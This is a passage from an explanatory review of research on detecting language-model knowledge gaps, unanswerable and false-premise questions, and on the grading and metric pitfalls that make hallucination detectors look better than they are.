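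Their other experiment gives a stronger reason for caution about earlier probes. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize from the text alone.

In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models' outputs on multiple-choice questions with a simple reading of their hidden states. They averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 labeled questions, and used this average to choose answers. On three knowledge benchmarks, this method was 3.4 to 26.0 percentage points less accurate than the best output-based method, across all 36 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which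 tests common misconceptions, it was more accurate than the output for 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. However, a version that used only the answers, without the questions, kept 96% of the accuracy, so most of the advantage seems to come from recognizing true statements rather than from detecting a model's confident errors. The advantage disappeared for Qwen2.5 14B, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the outputs of larger models come to match this signal.

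The gain also varies between models in ways that size doesn't explain. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes with classifiers given only features of the question, such as its words and topic. The table shows the probe's accuracy lead in percentage points on balanced sets of factual questions.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4.4 | 9.6 |
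| Qwen3-4B | 5.8 | Not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24.9 | 21.3 |

Llama declined many of the questions, so its probe might only have detected upcoming refusals. But when Kazei removed the refusals, the lead was still 20.8 points on PopQA and 17.7 on TriviaQA. Llama's probe also kept 81% of its advantage over always guessing the more common label when moved to another dataset without retraining. Kazei suggests that this is because Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly, which the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma don't describe. If this explanation is right, training can make a model's knowledge gaps easier to read from its hidden states. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, because the models differ in many other ways. The comparison also left out output probabilities.

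Kazei also found that a signal for refusing differs from one for knowing. Pushing Qwen's hidden states away from refusal made the model attempt questions it had declined, but most of the new answers were wrong. Pushing the states in the direction the correctness probe had learned didn't reliably produce correct answers either.

Comparing several answers to the same question is a way to rule out difficulty as an explanation. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with a model that runs its layers four times for each token. A probe read the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning on logic problems, before it had stated an answer. Its AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. On a second set of problems, adding hidden states to a baseline that included question difficulty raised the AUROC by only about 0.05, a gain too uncertain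 to distinguish from zero. But in 73 pairs of one right and one wrong answer to the same problem, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, which difficulty can't explain. However, a language model trained to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, which means much of the signal was visible in the text.

### Which objections matter for detection?

A probe can help someone decide which answers to check even if the model has no self-knowledge, because recognizing hard questions or obscure names can be enough to rank risky answers above safe ones. The finding that another model's states predict errors equally well on ordinary test sets is therefore evidence against privileged self-knowledge, but it doesn't weaken the case for using probes to detect likely errors.

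Strong output baselines weaken the case for internal access. If token probabilities and the answer's text work nearly as well as hidden states, an outside user loses little by not having the weights. For a developer who already runs the model, reading hidden states takes little extra work, so even a gain of 0.03 may be worth having. Poor transfer is a more serious practical problem, because a detector that fails on a new kind of question needs new labeled examples, and users can't tell from its scores that it has failed.

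The probes tested so far fail to detect one class of errors, associated hallucinations. If Llama's refusal rates after training on unassociated errors applied equally to popular and obscure subjects, the model would decline about two thirds of the questions about the most popular subjects that it would otherwise get wrong. The error rate among the answers it still gave on those subjects would fall from 48% to about 31%. Roughly six in ten of the remaining errors would be associated ones, such as the claim that Obama was born in Chicago. Adding more unassociated examples to the training data would do little to reduce these errors, but looking up Obama's birthplace in an encyclopedia would correct that one.

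Hidden knowledge doesn't undermine detection either. If a model fails to produce a fact in 1,000 attempts, that is a knowledge gap for anyone using it, whatever a probe finds inside the model. Hidden knowledge does affect the remedy, because better recall could in principle fill the gap without external retrieval. So far, though, the probe can identify the right answer only when someone else supplies it.

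## Is an unanswerable question detected in the same way as a missing fact?

The detectors described so far predict whether a model's answer will be right, but some questions have no right answer, however much a model knows. For example, power plants don't store current. If someone asks how they do, a system that treats the question as a knowledge gap will search for a storage method that doesn't exist instead of correcting the user. A model's confidence in its answer hardly distinguishes unanswerable questions from missing facts. Its hidden states distinguish them better, although the best results come from test questions that are easy to sort by wording alone.

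### Kinds of unanswerable question

Unanswerable questions go wrong in different ways, and each kind calls for a different response.

| Kind | Example | Helpful response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | How do power plants store current? | Correct the premise |
| Missing information | How much of a drug does my dog need at 5 mg per kg? | Ask what the dog weighs |
| Nobody knows | Are we alone in the universe? | Say that nobody knows |
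| Matter of taste | Would you rather visit space or the deep sea? | Say that it depends on the person |
| Impossible by rule | What is the cotangent of −540°? | Explain that it is undefined |

The dog's dose is an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a test that combines 20 datasets. The test also includes questions whose answers have changed since the model's training, like the one about the latest Summer Olympics, but those involve knowledge gaps.

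Much of the research uses SelfAware, a dataset that Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They collected 2,858 candidate unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora. Three analysts, who could use search engines, judged each question independently, and the dataset kept only the 1,032 that all three considered unanswerable. In a sample of 100 of these, the largest groups were matters of taste (27%), questions without a scientific consensus (25%) and philosophical questions (23%). The 2,337 answerable questions come from three older sets of trivia and reading-comprehension questions. Yin and colleagues chose the ones closest in meaning to the unanswerable questions, but some unanswerable questions, such as those about alien life, still don't read much like trivia.

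Some of the labels are debatable. One question labeled unanswerable asks how long $24 will last someone who spends $3 or $5 a week, and a reasonable answer is eight weeks at $3 or just under five at $5. Two volunteers who sorted 100 of the questions had an average F1 score of 85% against the labels.

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) consists of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Two workers read the most upvoted reply to each question and decided whether it corrected something the question took for granted, and a third settled disagreements. Of the 8,466 questions, 26% had a false premise, including the one about power plants. Some false premises are subtle. One person asks how martial artists can punch a cement block without breaking a hand, and the reply explains that the blocks aren't very strong. The percentage depends on the definition,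 and Yu and colleagues note that leaving out partly wrong premises gives about 10% on the same forum.

### Two signals for two problems

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the same signal can catch both wrong answers and unanswerable questions. Five open models with 2 to 14 billion weights each answered a sample of SelfAware questions, half of them answerable. Wagner sorted the questions into three groups:

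- **Correct:** answerable, and the model got it right.
- **Wrong:** answerable, but the model got it wrong.
- **Unanswerable:** no correct answer exists.

For each question, Wagner recorded the model's answer confidence (the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and the entropy of the first token) and its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers. Wagner then trained the same simple kind of classifier on each set of measurements, once to separate correct answers from wrong ones and once to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

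| Signal | Correct or wrong | Answerable or unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 |
| Hidden state | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 |

The average scores for Gemma 2 2B show why one signal isn't enough. Wagner standardized both scores so that 0 is the average.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer confidence | 0.77 | −0.23 | −0.05 |
| Answerability, from the hidden state | 0.90 | 0.86 | −0.90 |

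Low confidence suggests that something is wrong, but gives little indication of whether the model is missing a fact or the question is unanswerable. The answerability score, by contrast, clearly separates unanswerable questions from the rest, but is nearly the same for questions Gemma got right as for those it got wrong. The other four models showed the same pattern, with small variations.

### What the controls exclude

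To test whether an AUROC of 0.97–0.99 on SelfAware measures answerability, Wagner trained a classifier only on the words in each question, ignoring their order and using no language model. It reached 0.87. Most of the signal in SelfAware is therefore available from vocabulary, because the answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources. The higher scores do not show that the problem is nearly solved.

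The training labels could also have produced the pattern. They put questions the models answered correctly and wrongly in one group, so training did not teach the classifier to separate them. Wagner retrained it without the questions that the models had answered wrongly. It still grouped those questions with the answerable ones, separating them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98. This rules out the labels as the cause, but not vocabulary, since the questions that models got right and wrong come from the same trivia and reading sets.

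Wagner also asked the models directly whether they could answer, using P(IK). This gave an AUROC of 0.88 for Gemma and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.61–0.66 for the three Qwen models. A model's output can therefore show that a question is unanswerable even when the probability of its answer doesn't.

In the last control, Wagner tested for a signal beyond vocabulary by asking Gemma matching questions about real and invented countries. The classifier trained on SelfAware separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.76, and answer confidence separated them with an AUROC of 0.90. A question about an invented country has no answer, but to a detector it resembles a question about an unfamiliar name, so the usual signs of missing knowledge appear. For the same reason, the nonexistent Storyhouse bookstore may be easier to detect than a false premise about something familiar, such as power plants.

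### False premises from real users

CREPE is a harder test because its sound and unsound questions come from the same forum. Wagner used 500 of each. The table gives the range of AUROCs for the five models.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer confidence, with a trained classifier | 0.50–0.58 |
| P(True) | 0.54–0.58 |
| P(IK) | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking whether the premise is sound | 0.43–0.67 |
| The question's words alone | 0.59 |
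| Hidden state, classifier trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Hidden state, classifier trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Hidden state, difference between group averages | 0.74–0.78 |

The models were about as confident on questions with false premises as on sound ones. This makes sense because a model can write plenty about a familiar topic even if the question is confused. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound didn't help much either. On average, Qwen2.5 7B put the probability that a question was sound at 93% for sound questions and 84% for those with false premises.

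Hidden states contain a moderate signal that vocabulary doesn't explain, though the vocabulary baseline is weak because it ignores word order. Wagner didn't test whether another model's hidden states would do as well, but that matters less here than for missing facts, because a false premise is false whichever model answers. A detector could just as well use a different model to judge the question.

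### Answering only when both scores are high

Wagner's policy uses both scores. The model answers only if

answerability ≥ τ_A and answer confidence ≥ τ_C

where τ_A and τ_C are thresholds. Suppose that both are 0, and take Gemma's average scores. The average correct case passes both tests. The average wrong case fails only on confidence, which suggests looking up the fact. The average unanswerable case fails clearly on answerability, which suggests checking the premise or asking the user what they mean. A single threshold on confidence would reject both of the failing cases without showing which remedy to use.

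Wagner chose the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another against two limits. The model could answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most 50% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have given. Both limits had to hold with 90% confidence. Wagner used a third part of the data to measure how many correct answers the model still gave. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, for which all four policies met both limits.

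| Policy | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|
| Threshold on confidence | 31% |
| Threshold on answerability | 44% |
| Both thresholds | 75% |
| One threshold on a learned mix of the two scores | 81% |

These percentages are based on only 16 correct answers, so the last two policies differ by a single question. The two-threshold policy met both limits for only two of the five models. When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits of the data, the policy met both limits 68 times with Llama and 18 times with Gemma. The 50% limit on wrong answers is lenient, but no stricter limit passed for any model, partly because each test set contained only 18 to 22 wrong answers. The experiment therefore supports using both signals, but it is too small to show how best to combine them.

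### A direction for unanswerability

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) had already found signs of unanswerability in hidden states. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory Unanswerablity*, they gave three models a passage and a question that the passage might not answer. One of the models, Flan-T5, almost always answered anyway. On questions from Google searches, its F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions was 5.7%. Mentioning in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable raised the score to 85.6%, but it also lowered the three models' F1 on answerable questions by an average of 8.3%. A linear probe on the hidden state for the first word of the answer reached 86.1% without this hint, so the information was available even when the model failed to use it.

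In another test, Slobodkin and colleagues took a second model, Flan-UL2, and erased from its hidden states the information that the probe used. The model's F1 score for identifying unanswerable questions fell from 50.1% to 31.2%, which is evidence that it uses some of this information when it answers.

A probe trained on one dataset may fail on the next. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2026), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a signal that transfers better:

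1. At each layer, and at several tokens after the question, subtract the average hidden state for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. Each difference is a candidate direction v.
2. Add each candidate to the model's hidden states, and keep the one that most increases the probability of the reply "unanswerable".
3. Score a new question by how far its hidden state h points in that direction: score = h · v/|v|.
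4. Call the question unanswerable if the score exceeds a threshold.

They tested this on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with four sets of questions about passages. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, an ordinary probe found about 87% of the unanswerable questions and the direction found about 83%. On new datasets, the probe's recall fell by an average of 30.2% and the direction's by 7.4%.

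The directions also worked on questions without passages, with F1 scores of 71–79% on SelfAware but only 59–62% on CREPE when the threshold was adjusted to each dataset. Without this adjustment, the scores fell to 46–57% on SelfAware and 36–46% on CREPE, so applying the method to a new kind of question still requires some labeled examples. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 of the method's errors on passage questions and found that the dataset's label was wrong in 26.

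Adding more of the direction to the hidden states made the models decline 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these rates to 19.4% and 2.0%. The direction can therefore control how readily a model abstains, but adding a lot of it doesn't make the model better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. Lavi and colleagues had selected the direction for its effect on abstention, so some effect was to be expected.

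### Recognition without refusal

Models often answer a question even if their hidden states indicate that it has no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues tested how often models abstained when they should have, using models from 2024 and early 2025 that are no longer representative of the best. The rate ranged from nearly perfect on one dataset to nearly zero on a dataset of medical questions with missing details. Two models with additional reasoning training abstained 24% less on average than the versions without it, even on math and science questions. Giving them more tokens for thinking generally improved their accuracy but made them abstain even less.

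Part of the reason may be what developers reward. Kirichenko and colleagues compared successive training stages of Tülu 3, an open model, and found that the stage rewarding verifiably correct answers reduced abstention. This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing.

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2026), Liu, Liu and colleagues studied what five small reasoning models do while working on 1,000 math problems that each have a flaw, such as a missing number. One problem asks for the result of an operation ⊗ without defining it. The models were told to answer "I don't know" if a problem was unsolvable. They correctly abstained on 18–52% of the problems and invented an answer to 17–29%. On the remaining 31–54%, they were still reasoning when they ran out of tokens, sometimes after writing that information was missing.

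Liu and colleagues then interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked for an answer. Models correctly answered "I don't know" at least once on 53–85% of the problems where they had run out of tokens, and on 19–47% of those where they had invented an answer. Each interruption gave a model another chance to abstain, so these figures may overstate how firmly it had recognized the flaw. When asked at the same points why the problem was unanswerable, the models explained it correctly for 81–99% of the problems, but the question itself revealed that there was a flaw. Probes provide better evidence because they don't prompt the model. By the end of the reasoning, most probes distinguished flawed problems from sound ones with over 80% accuracy.

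The models' confidence in "I don't know" was lower when they went on to answer, so the signal may have been too weak to stop them. To remedy this, Liu and colleagues used a probe to check the hidden states after each segment of the reasoning. If the probe indicates a flawed problem, the program inserts an instruction not to make assumptions and ends the reasoning. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, this raised correct abstentions from 54% to 78% on a separate set of flawed problems. Across the five models, accuracy on the solvable versions fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

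Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, offer a different explanation, based on questions that are impossible by rule. One asks for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined, but models may answer 0. In 11 models with up to 70 billion weights, a single direction separated impossible math and code questions from valid ones before the model answered, with an average AUROC of 0.939. Question difficulty doesn't explain this, because the same method reached only 0.61 when separating hard valid questions from easy ones.

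Du and Hu compared this direction with the one that models use to refuse harmful requests, and found an average cosine of 0.087, where 1 means that two directions are the same and 0 means that they are perpendicular. They conclude that models register the impossibility, but that training to refuse harmful requests doesn't connect this signal to refusal. The low cosine is weak evidence on its own, because most pairs of directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a question about an undefined cotangent has little in common with a harmful request. A more relevant comparison is with the direction that separates impossible questions that a model challenged from those it answered anyway. The average cosine between that direction and the original one was 0.40, so the directions for recognizing the problem and acting on it overlap only partly.

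Changing the hidden states along the recognition direction also changed behavior. In Mistral 7B, this made the model challenge valid questions or answer impossible ones 33 to 44 percentage points more often than changes along a random direction did. Three other models gave mixed results. Du and Hu limit their claims to questions that are impossible by rule, and the effect was much weaker for questions whose answers were missing from a passage.

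A simpler remedy is to tell the model to watch for false premises, but this works badly if the model can't tell which ones are false. Wagner tested Llama 3.1 8B on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 without. The model challenged none of the false premises when given an ordinary prompt. When told to point out false assumptions, it challenged 74% of them but also 57% of the sound premises, for example by asserting that Neosporin is not an antibiotic.

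Wagner then used the probe to decide which questions would get the instruction.

| Who gets the instruction | False premises challenged | Sound questions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Every question | 74% | 57% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% |
| The 35% that the probe rates least answerable | 42% | 14% |

Wagner describes this as roughly tripling the precision of the challenges. By the usual definition of precision, the share of challenges that are justified, the published rates imply a rise from 56% to 75% when half the questions have false premises. On the forum, where only about a quarter do, precision would rise from about 30% to 50%, so half of the challenges would be mistaken. A justified challenge can also come with a wrong correction. When every question got the instruction, an automatic check confirmed Llama's correction for only 47% of the false premises.

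### Documents that don't settle the question

Retrieval can turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one, if the model must rely on the documents and they don't contain the answer. Documents can also contradict each other. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested whether hidden states distinguish these cases. They took 2,391 questions from three well-known datasets and replaced the names in the documents with made-up ones, so that models couldn't answer from memory. They then gave each question three different sets of five documents:

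- **Sufficient:** one document with the answer and four without it.
- **Insufficient:** five documents without the answer.
- **Conflicting:** two documents with different answers and three without any.

A separate linear classifier for each of 16 models used the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. These classifiers were 69–91% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing. A classifier that used only the words in the question and documents was 36% accurate, so vocabulary is a much weaker cue here than in SelfAware. The table compares the hidden-state classifier with the best of four prompts that told the model to report missing or conflicting evidence.

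| Model | Best prompt | Hidden-state classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34% | 82% |
| Qwen3 4B | 80% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 82% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 67% | 90% |

Prompting worked as well as the classifier for gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model tested. The advantage of reading hidden states may be smaller for models that can compare the documents step by step before they reply, but one model is weak evidence for this.

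The conflicts are also artificial. Huq and colleagues made the second document by copying the first and replacing the answer, so the classifier may have learned to recognize near-duplicates. Real sources that contradict each other usually differ in wording too. The classifier also became less accurate with more documents, or when the question came before the documents. It did transfer to RAGTruth, an outside collection of more natural material, with 84–92% accuracy for four families of models.

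A verdict of "insufficient" applies only to the documents at hand. The model may know the answer, and another search may find it. If the documents conflict, fetching more of the same kind may not help. It is better to report both answers or check which source is more reliable.

### Where a knowledge graph helps

Some false premises are easy to check against a database. Tan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *UAQFact*, used Wikidata to generate 6,985 unanswerable questions and as many answerable ones, in English and Chinese. The unanswerable ones are of three types:

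- **No overlap:** who edited the *Enneads* and also acted in *The Sixth Sense*?
- **Wrong time:** which city was Erfurt twinned with from 1957 to 1962? (Its first twinning began in 1971.)
- **Wrong options:** did Segestes belong to the Mohawk or the Khamti people? (He belonged to the Cherusci.)

Each question comes with the facts behind it, so Tan and colleagues could test whether a model knew those facts. Llama 3 passed this test for 73% of the unanswerable English questions but declined to answer only 39% of them. It also declined 18% of the answerable ones, so its two refusal rates differed by 21 percentage points. GPT-4 passed the test for 82% of the unanswerable questions, and its refusal rates differed by 63 points. Lucky guesses inflate the pass rates because the test was multiple choice, but models still seem to miss false premises even when they know the facts that would expose them.

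When the prompt included the relevant facts from Wikidata, Llama 3's difference rose from 21 to 75 points, and the average for three commercial models rose from 53 to 65. The added text also broke each question into steps, so the facts may not explain the whole gain.

The results also help explain why studies disagree about the effect of model size. Among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights, the gap between the refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions grew with size, but the rate for unanswerable questions fluctuated. Kirichenko and colleagues, who focused on the rate for unanswerable questions, found that size had almost no effect. Larger models may improve mainly by refusing fewer of the questions they should answer.

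A knowledge graph can help detect a false premise only if the premise concerns something the graph records. If Wikidata lists nobody who both edited the *Enneads* and acted in *The Sixth Sense*, that is convincing evidence that no such person exists, since about 17 centuries separate the two works. An empty result for two recent films would be weaker evidence, because their cast lists may be incomplete. The premises in CREPE are even harder to check, since they often concern how something works. The systems that Yu and colleagues tested in 2022 struggled to judge whether such premises were true, largely because they couldn't find passages that confirmed or refuted them. If a question leaves out the dog's weight, no database can supply it, so the model has to ask.

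## How is a detector tested, and when is its score misleading?

Testing a detector takes five steps:

1. Choose questions that have reference answers.
2. Have the model answer them.
3. Grade the answers, and decide which questions count as gaps.
4. Run the detector, and measure how well its scores separate the gaps from the facts that the model knows.
5. Repeat the measurement on questions, and preferably models, that played no part in building the detector.

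A mistake at any step can make a poor detector look good. Grading deserves the most attention, because every later number depends on the labels it produces.

### Why the labels must come from outside

Checking an intrinsic detector's output requires outside evidence, even though the detector itself uses none. Semantic entropy, for example, needs no training, but Farquhar and colleagues needed reference answers to compute its AUROC. Users also need labeled answers to choose a cut-off, because an entropy of, say, 1.03 nats doesn't correspond to any fixed chance of error.

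Correct statements are easy to collect, for instance from an encyclopedia, but labeled errors take more work. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that correct statements alone are usually not enough to detect hallucinations. They consider a list of possible worlds, each defined by the set of statements that are true in it, and one of these, K, is the real world. The model produces a set of statements G, and it hallucinates if G contains anything outside K. The detector receives the statements in K one at a time, and can check whether any given statement belongs to G or to any given possible world. After each statement, it outputs a verdict on whether the model hallucinates. It succeeds if all its verdicts are correct from some point on.

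The difficulty appears in a simple case with an endless list of statements, s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. In world n only the first n are true, and in one further world all of them are. The model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all are true. An adversary shows the detector s₁ over and over. The detector must eventually guess "hallucinates", since s₁ may be the only true statement. The adversary then shows s₂ until the detector makes the same guess, then s₃, and so on forever. Every statement turns out to be true, so the model never hallucinated, but the detector has guessed "hallucinates" infinitely many times.

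Labeled errors solve the problem. If only the first 1,000 statements are true, the detector will eventually see s₁₀₀₁ marked as false and can check that the model produces it. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for any countable list of worlds. (Their own example of an impossible case, in which world i contains the multiples of i, is actually solvable from true statements alone, because the smallest number shown eventually identifies the world.)

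The proofs assume that every statement is either true or false, that the examples contain no mistakes, that the model works without prompts, and that the detector has unlimited time and computing power. These assumptions make the detector's job easier, which strengthens the negative result. They weaken the positive one, because the detector in the proof waits for one of the model's errors to turn up in the labeled list, and nothing indicates when it has waited long enough. The theorem also concerns a verdict on the whole model that must eventually be right in every possible world. It doesn't rule out a detector that ranks single answers fairly well without labels, as sampling methods do.

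### Grading by shared words

Many studies grade answers with ROUGE-L, a measure that researchers developed for summaries. It finds the longest series of words that the answer and the reference have in the same order. Dividing its length by the length of the answer gives precision P, dividing by the length of the reference gives recall R, and

ROUGE-L = 2PR/(P + R)

A common rule counts an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3. The rule fails in both directions:

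| Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L | Label | In fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | The capital of France is Paris | 0.29 | Wrong | Right |
| Journalist | News reporter | 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1 October 1998 | 1 October 1999 | 0.67 | Right | Wrong |

A list of accepted aliases would fix the second row, but only if somebody had thought of "news reporter".

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) graded the same answers twice, once with ROUGE-L and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge, and compared the resulting AUROCs. The table covers two sets of questions. EigenScore is a detector that measures how much the hidden states of several sampled answers differ.

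| Model | Detector | Google searches, ROUGE-L | Google searches, judge | TriviaQA, ROUGE-L | TriviaQA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.843 | 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B | EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.775 | 0.652 |
| Mistral 7B | Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Perplexity | 0.709 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | EigenScore | 0.816 | 0.686 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
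| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic entropy | 0.778 | 0.742 | 0.769 | 0.832 |

Perplexity's score fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a drop of 31%. The paper gives the drop as 45.9% because it divides the difference by the new score instead of the old one. Chance level is 0.5, so perplexity lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Other scores barely changed, and for Llama on TriviaQA two of the three rose.

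Grading errors can raise or lower a detector's score. Random errors pull it toward 0.5. If half the questions are gaps and a grader mislabels a random 10% of each group, even a perfect detector gets an AUROC of only 0.90. But errors related to what the detector measures inflate the score. The grader ROUGE-L marks nearly all long answers as wrong, including every answer above about 100 tokens in one of the paper's tests. The detector EigenScore had a correlation with answer length of 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. A detector can therefore predict ROUGE-L's labels just by responding to length. Lengthening answers by repeating their sentences, which changes no facts, raised the measured AUROC on the Google questions from 0.852 to 0.964.

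Length is also a real sign of error. With the judge's labels and example answers in the prompt, the average length of the sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. A new detector should at least be shown to outperform answer length.

### Faulty judges and arbitrary cut-offs

Model judges make mistakes too. For *The Illusion of Progress*, three people graded 200 of Mistral's answers, a sample chosen to include many on which the judge and ROUGE-L disagreed. The judge and ROUGE-L each caught 95.7% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 73.6% of the judge's "wrong" verdicts and only 40.1% of ROUGE-L's. Both methods would probably do better on a typical sample. The study also counted refusals as hallucinations, which makes sense when looking for knowledge gaps but not when looking for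 false statements.

Even with perfect grading, researchers must decide how often a model has to answer correctly to count as knowing a fact. Chen and colleagues count a question as known if the model's single greedy answer is right, which they call a fast proxy. Suppose a model gives the right one-word answer 40% of the time and two wrong ones 30% each. Greedy decoding picks the right answer, so the fact counts as known. If the model instead gives the right answer 45% of the time and a single wrong one 55%, the fact counts as unknown, although the model gives the right answer more often. The eight-sample rule of Aijaz and colleagues would usually class the fact as weak in both cases. Removing such in-between cases, as the GRADE experiments did, avoids arbitrary labels but makes the test easier than real use.

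Settings that seem unrelated to knowledge can also distort labels. Kirin first limited a model to 224 tokens on grade-school math problems, and 60.6% of its answers counted as correct. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers a program could read were correct. Many of the original "errors" were answers the limit had cut off, so a probe trained on those labels would have learned partly to predict long solutions.

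### What each metric measures

AUROC measures ranking and nothing else. Someone who wants to use a detector usually has a more specific question.

**How often will the model be wrong if it answers only when the detector allows it?** A risk–coverage curve shows this. Coverage is the share of questions the model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the earlier AUROC example, the four gaps scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the six known facts scored 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If the model answers the questions with the lowest scores first, and gets every gap wrong and every known fact right, the curve is as follows.

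| Coverage | Wrong answers | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| 80% | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| 50% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |

**How much of the possible benefit does the detector deliver?** The prediction rejection ratio condenses such a curve into one number. A common version averages the accuracy of the answered questions over every level of coverage, and compares the result with a random and a perfect order:

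PRR = (detector − random) / (perfect − random)

In the example, the averages are 81.1% for the detector, 60% for a random order and 88.7% for a perfect one, so the ratio is 0.74. A ratio of 0 means the detector is no better than rejecting answers at random, and a negative ratio means it is worse.

**Can users take the detector's percentages literally?** Expected calibration error measures this. A program sorts the answers into groups by confidence, and then computes

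ECE = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in group b. Suppose that a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 40 with 50% confidence, and that 80% of the former and 50% of the latter are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

These metrics can rank detectors differently. Chen and colleagues report three of them, multiplied by 100, for Phi-3-mini on trivia questions. They also computed another signal, internal semantic similarity, from the model's inner layers.

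| Signal | AUROC | Rejection ratio | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal semantic similarity | 48.7 | −2.4 | 0.3 |
| P(Yes) at the last token and layer | 64.9 | 27.7 | 5.4 |
| Internal Confidence | 64.7 | 30.1 | 7.9 |

The signal with almost perfect calibration does not separate known from unknown questions at all. Internal Confidence is slightly worse than P(Yes) on AUROC and calibration but better on the rejection ratio, so a paper that reported only one metric could make either look better.

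### Common gaps and rare gaps

None of these numbers gives the detector's precision, which depends on how common gaps are. Suppose a detector flags 80% of gaps and 20% of known facts in each of two sets of 1,000 questions. One set has 900 gaps, as a set of obscure facts might for a small model. The other has 50, as a set of everyday questions might for a strong model.

| | 900 gaps | 50 gaps |
|---|---|---|
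| Gaps flagged | 720 | 40 |
| Known facts flagged | 20 | 190 |
| Precision of the detector | 97.3% | 17.4% |
| Precision of flagging everything | 90% | 5% |

On the first set, flagging everything is 90% precise and finds every gap. It also scores higher than the detector on accuracy (90% versus 80%) and F1 (94.7% versus 87.8%), although it provides no information about any question. On the second set, the detector is more than three times as precise as flagging everything, but more than four out of five of its warnings are false alarms. Its AUROC would be the same on both sets if gaps and known facts were as easy to tell apart in one as in the other.

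Precision at a fixed recall shows the problem. If a user needs to find 80% of the gaps in the second set and wants at least half of the warnings to be right, the detector can flag at most 40 of the 950 known facts, or 4.2%. Many published tests use balanced sets, with half positive and half negative cases, where the same detector would have a precision of 80%. To know how it would do on their own questions, readers have to recompute precision with their own share of gaps.

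### Controls for shortcuts

A detector can score well by using a feature that merely correlates with the model's knowledge gaps in the test data. The simplest check is to compare it with a baseline that has access only to the suspected shortcut. For example, a classifier given only the words of each question scored above 0.85 on SelfAware, and baselines given only the model's output matched many probes.

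*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) applied this idea to 22 detectors and six datasets. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct answer and a made-up one. The paper's baseline measures only how similar the made-up answer's wording is to the reference answer's, without using the model. It had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of general questions, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On the other two datasets, which have no answers in the prompt, it scored at chance.

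The detectors then did much worse as well. On HaluBench, one of these two datasets, detectors that needed no labels were near chance, while two trained probes reached about 0.91. These were Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 method and DRIFT, a new probe that reads how hidden states change between layers. On RAGTruth, which tests whether answers stick to supplied documents, all 22 detectors scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

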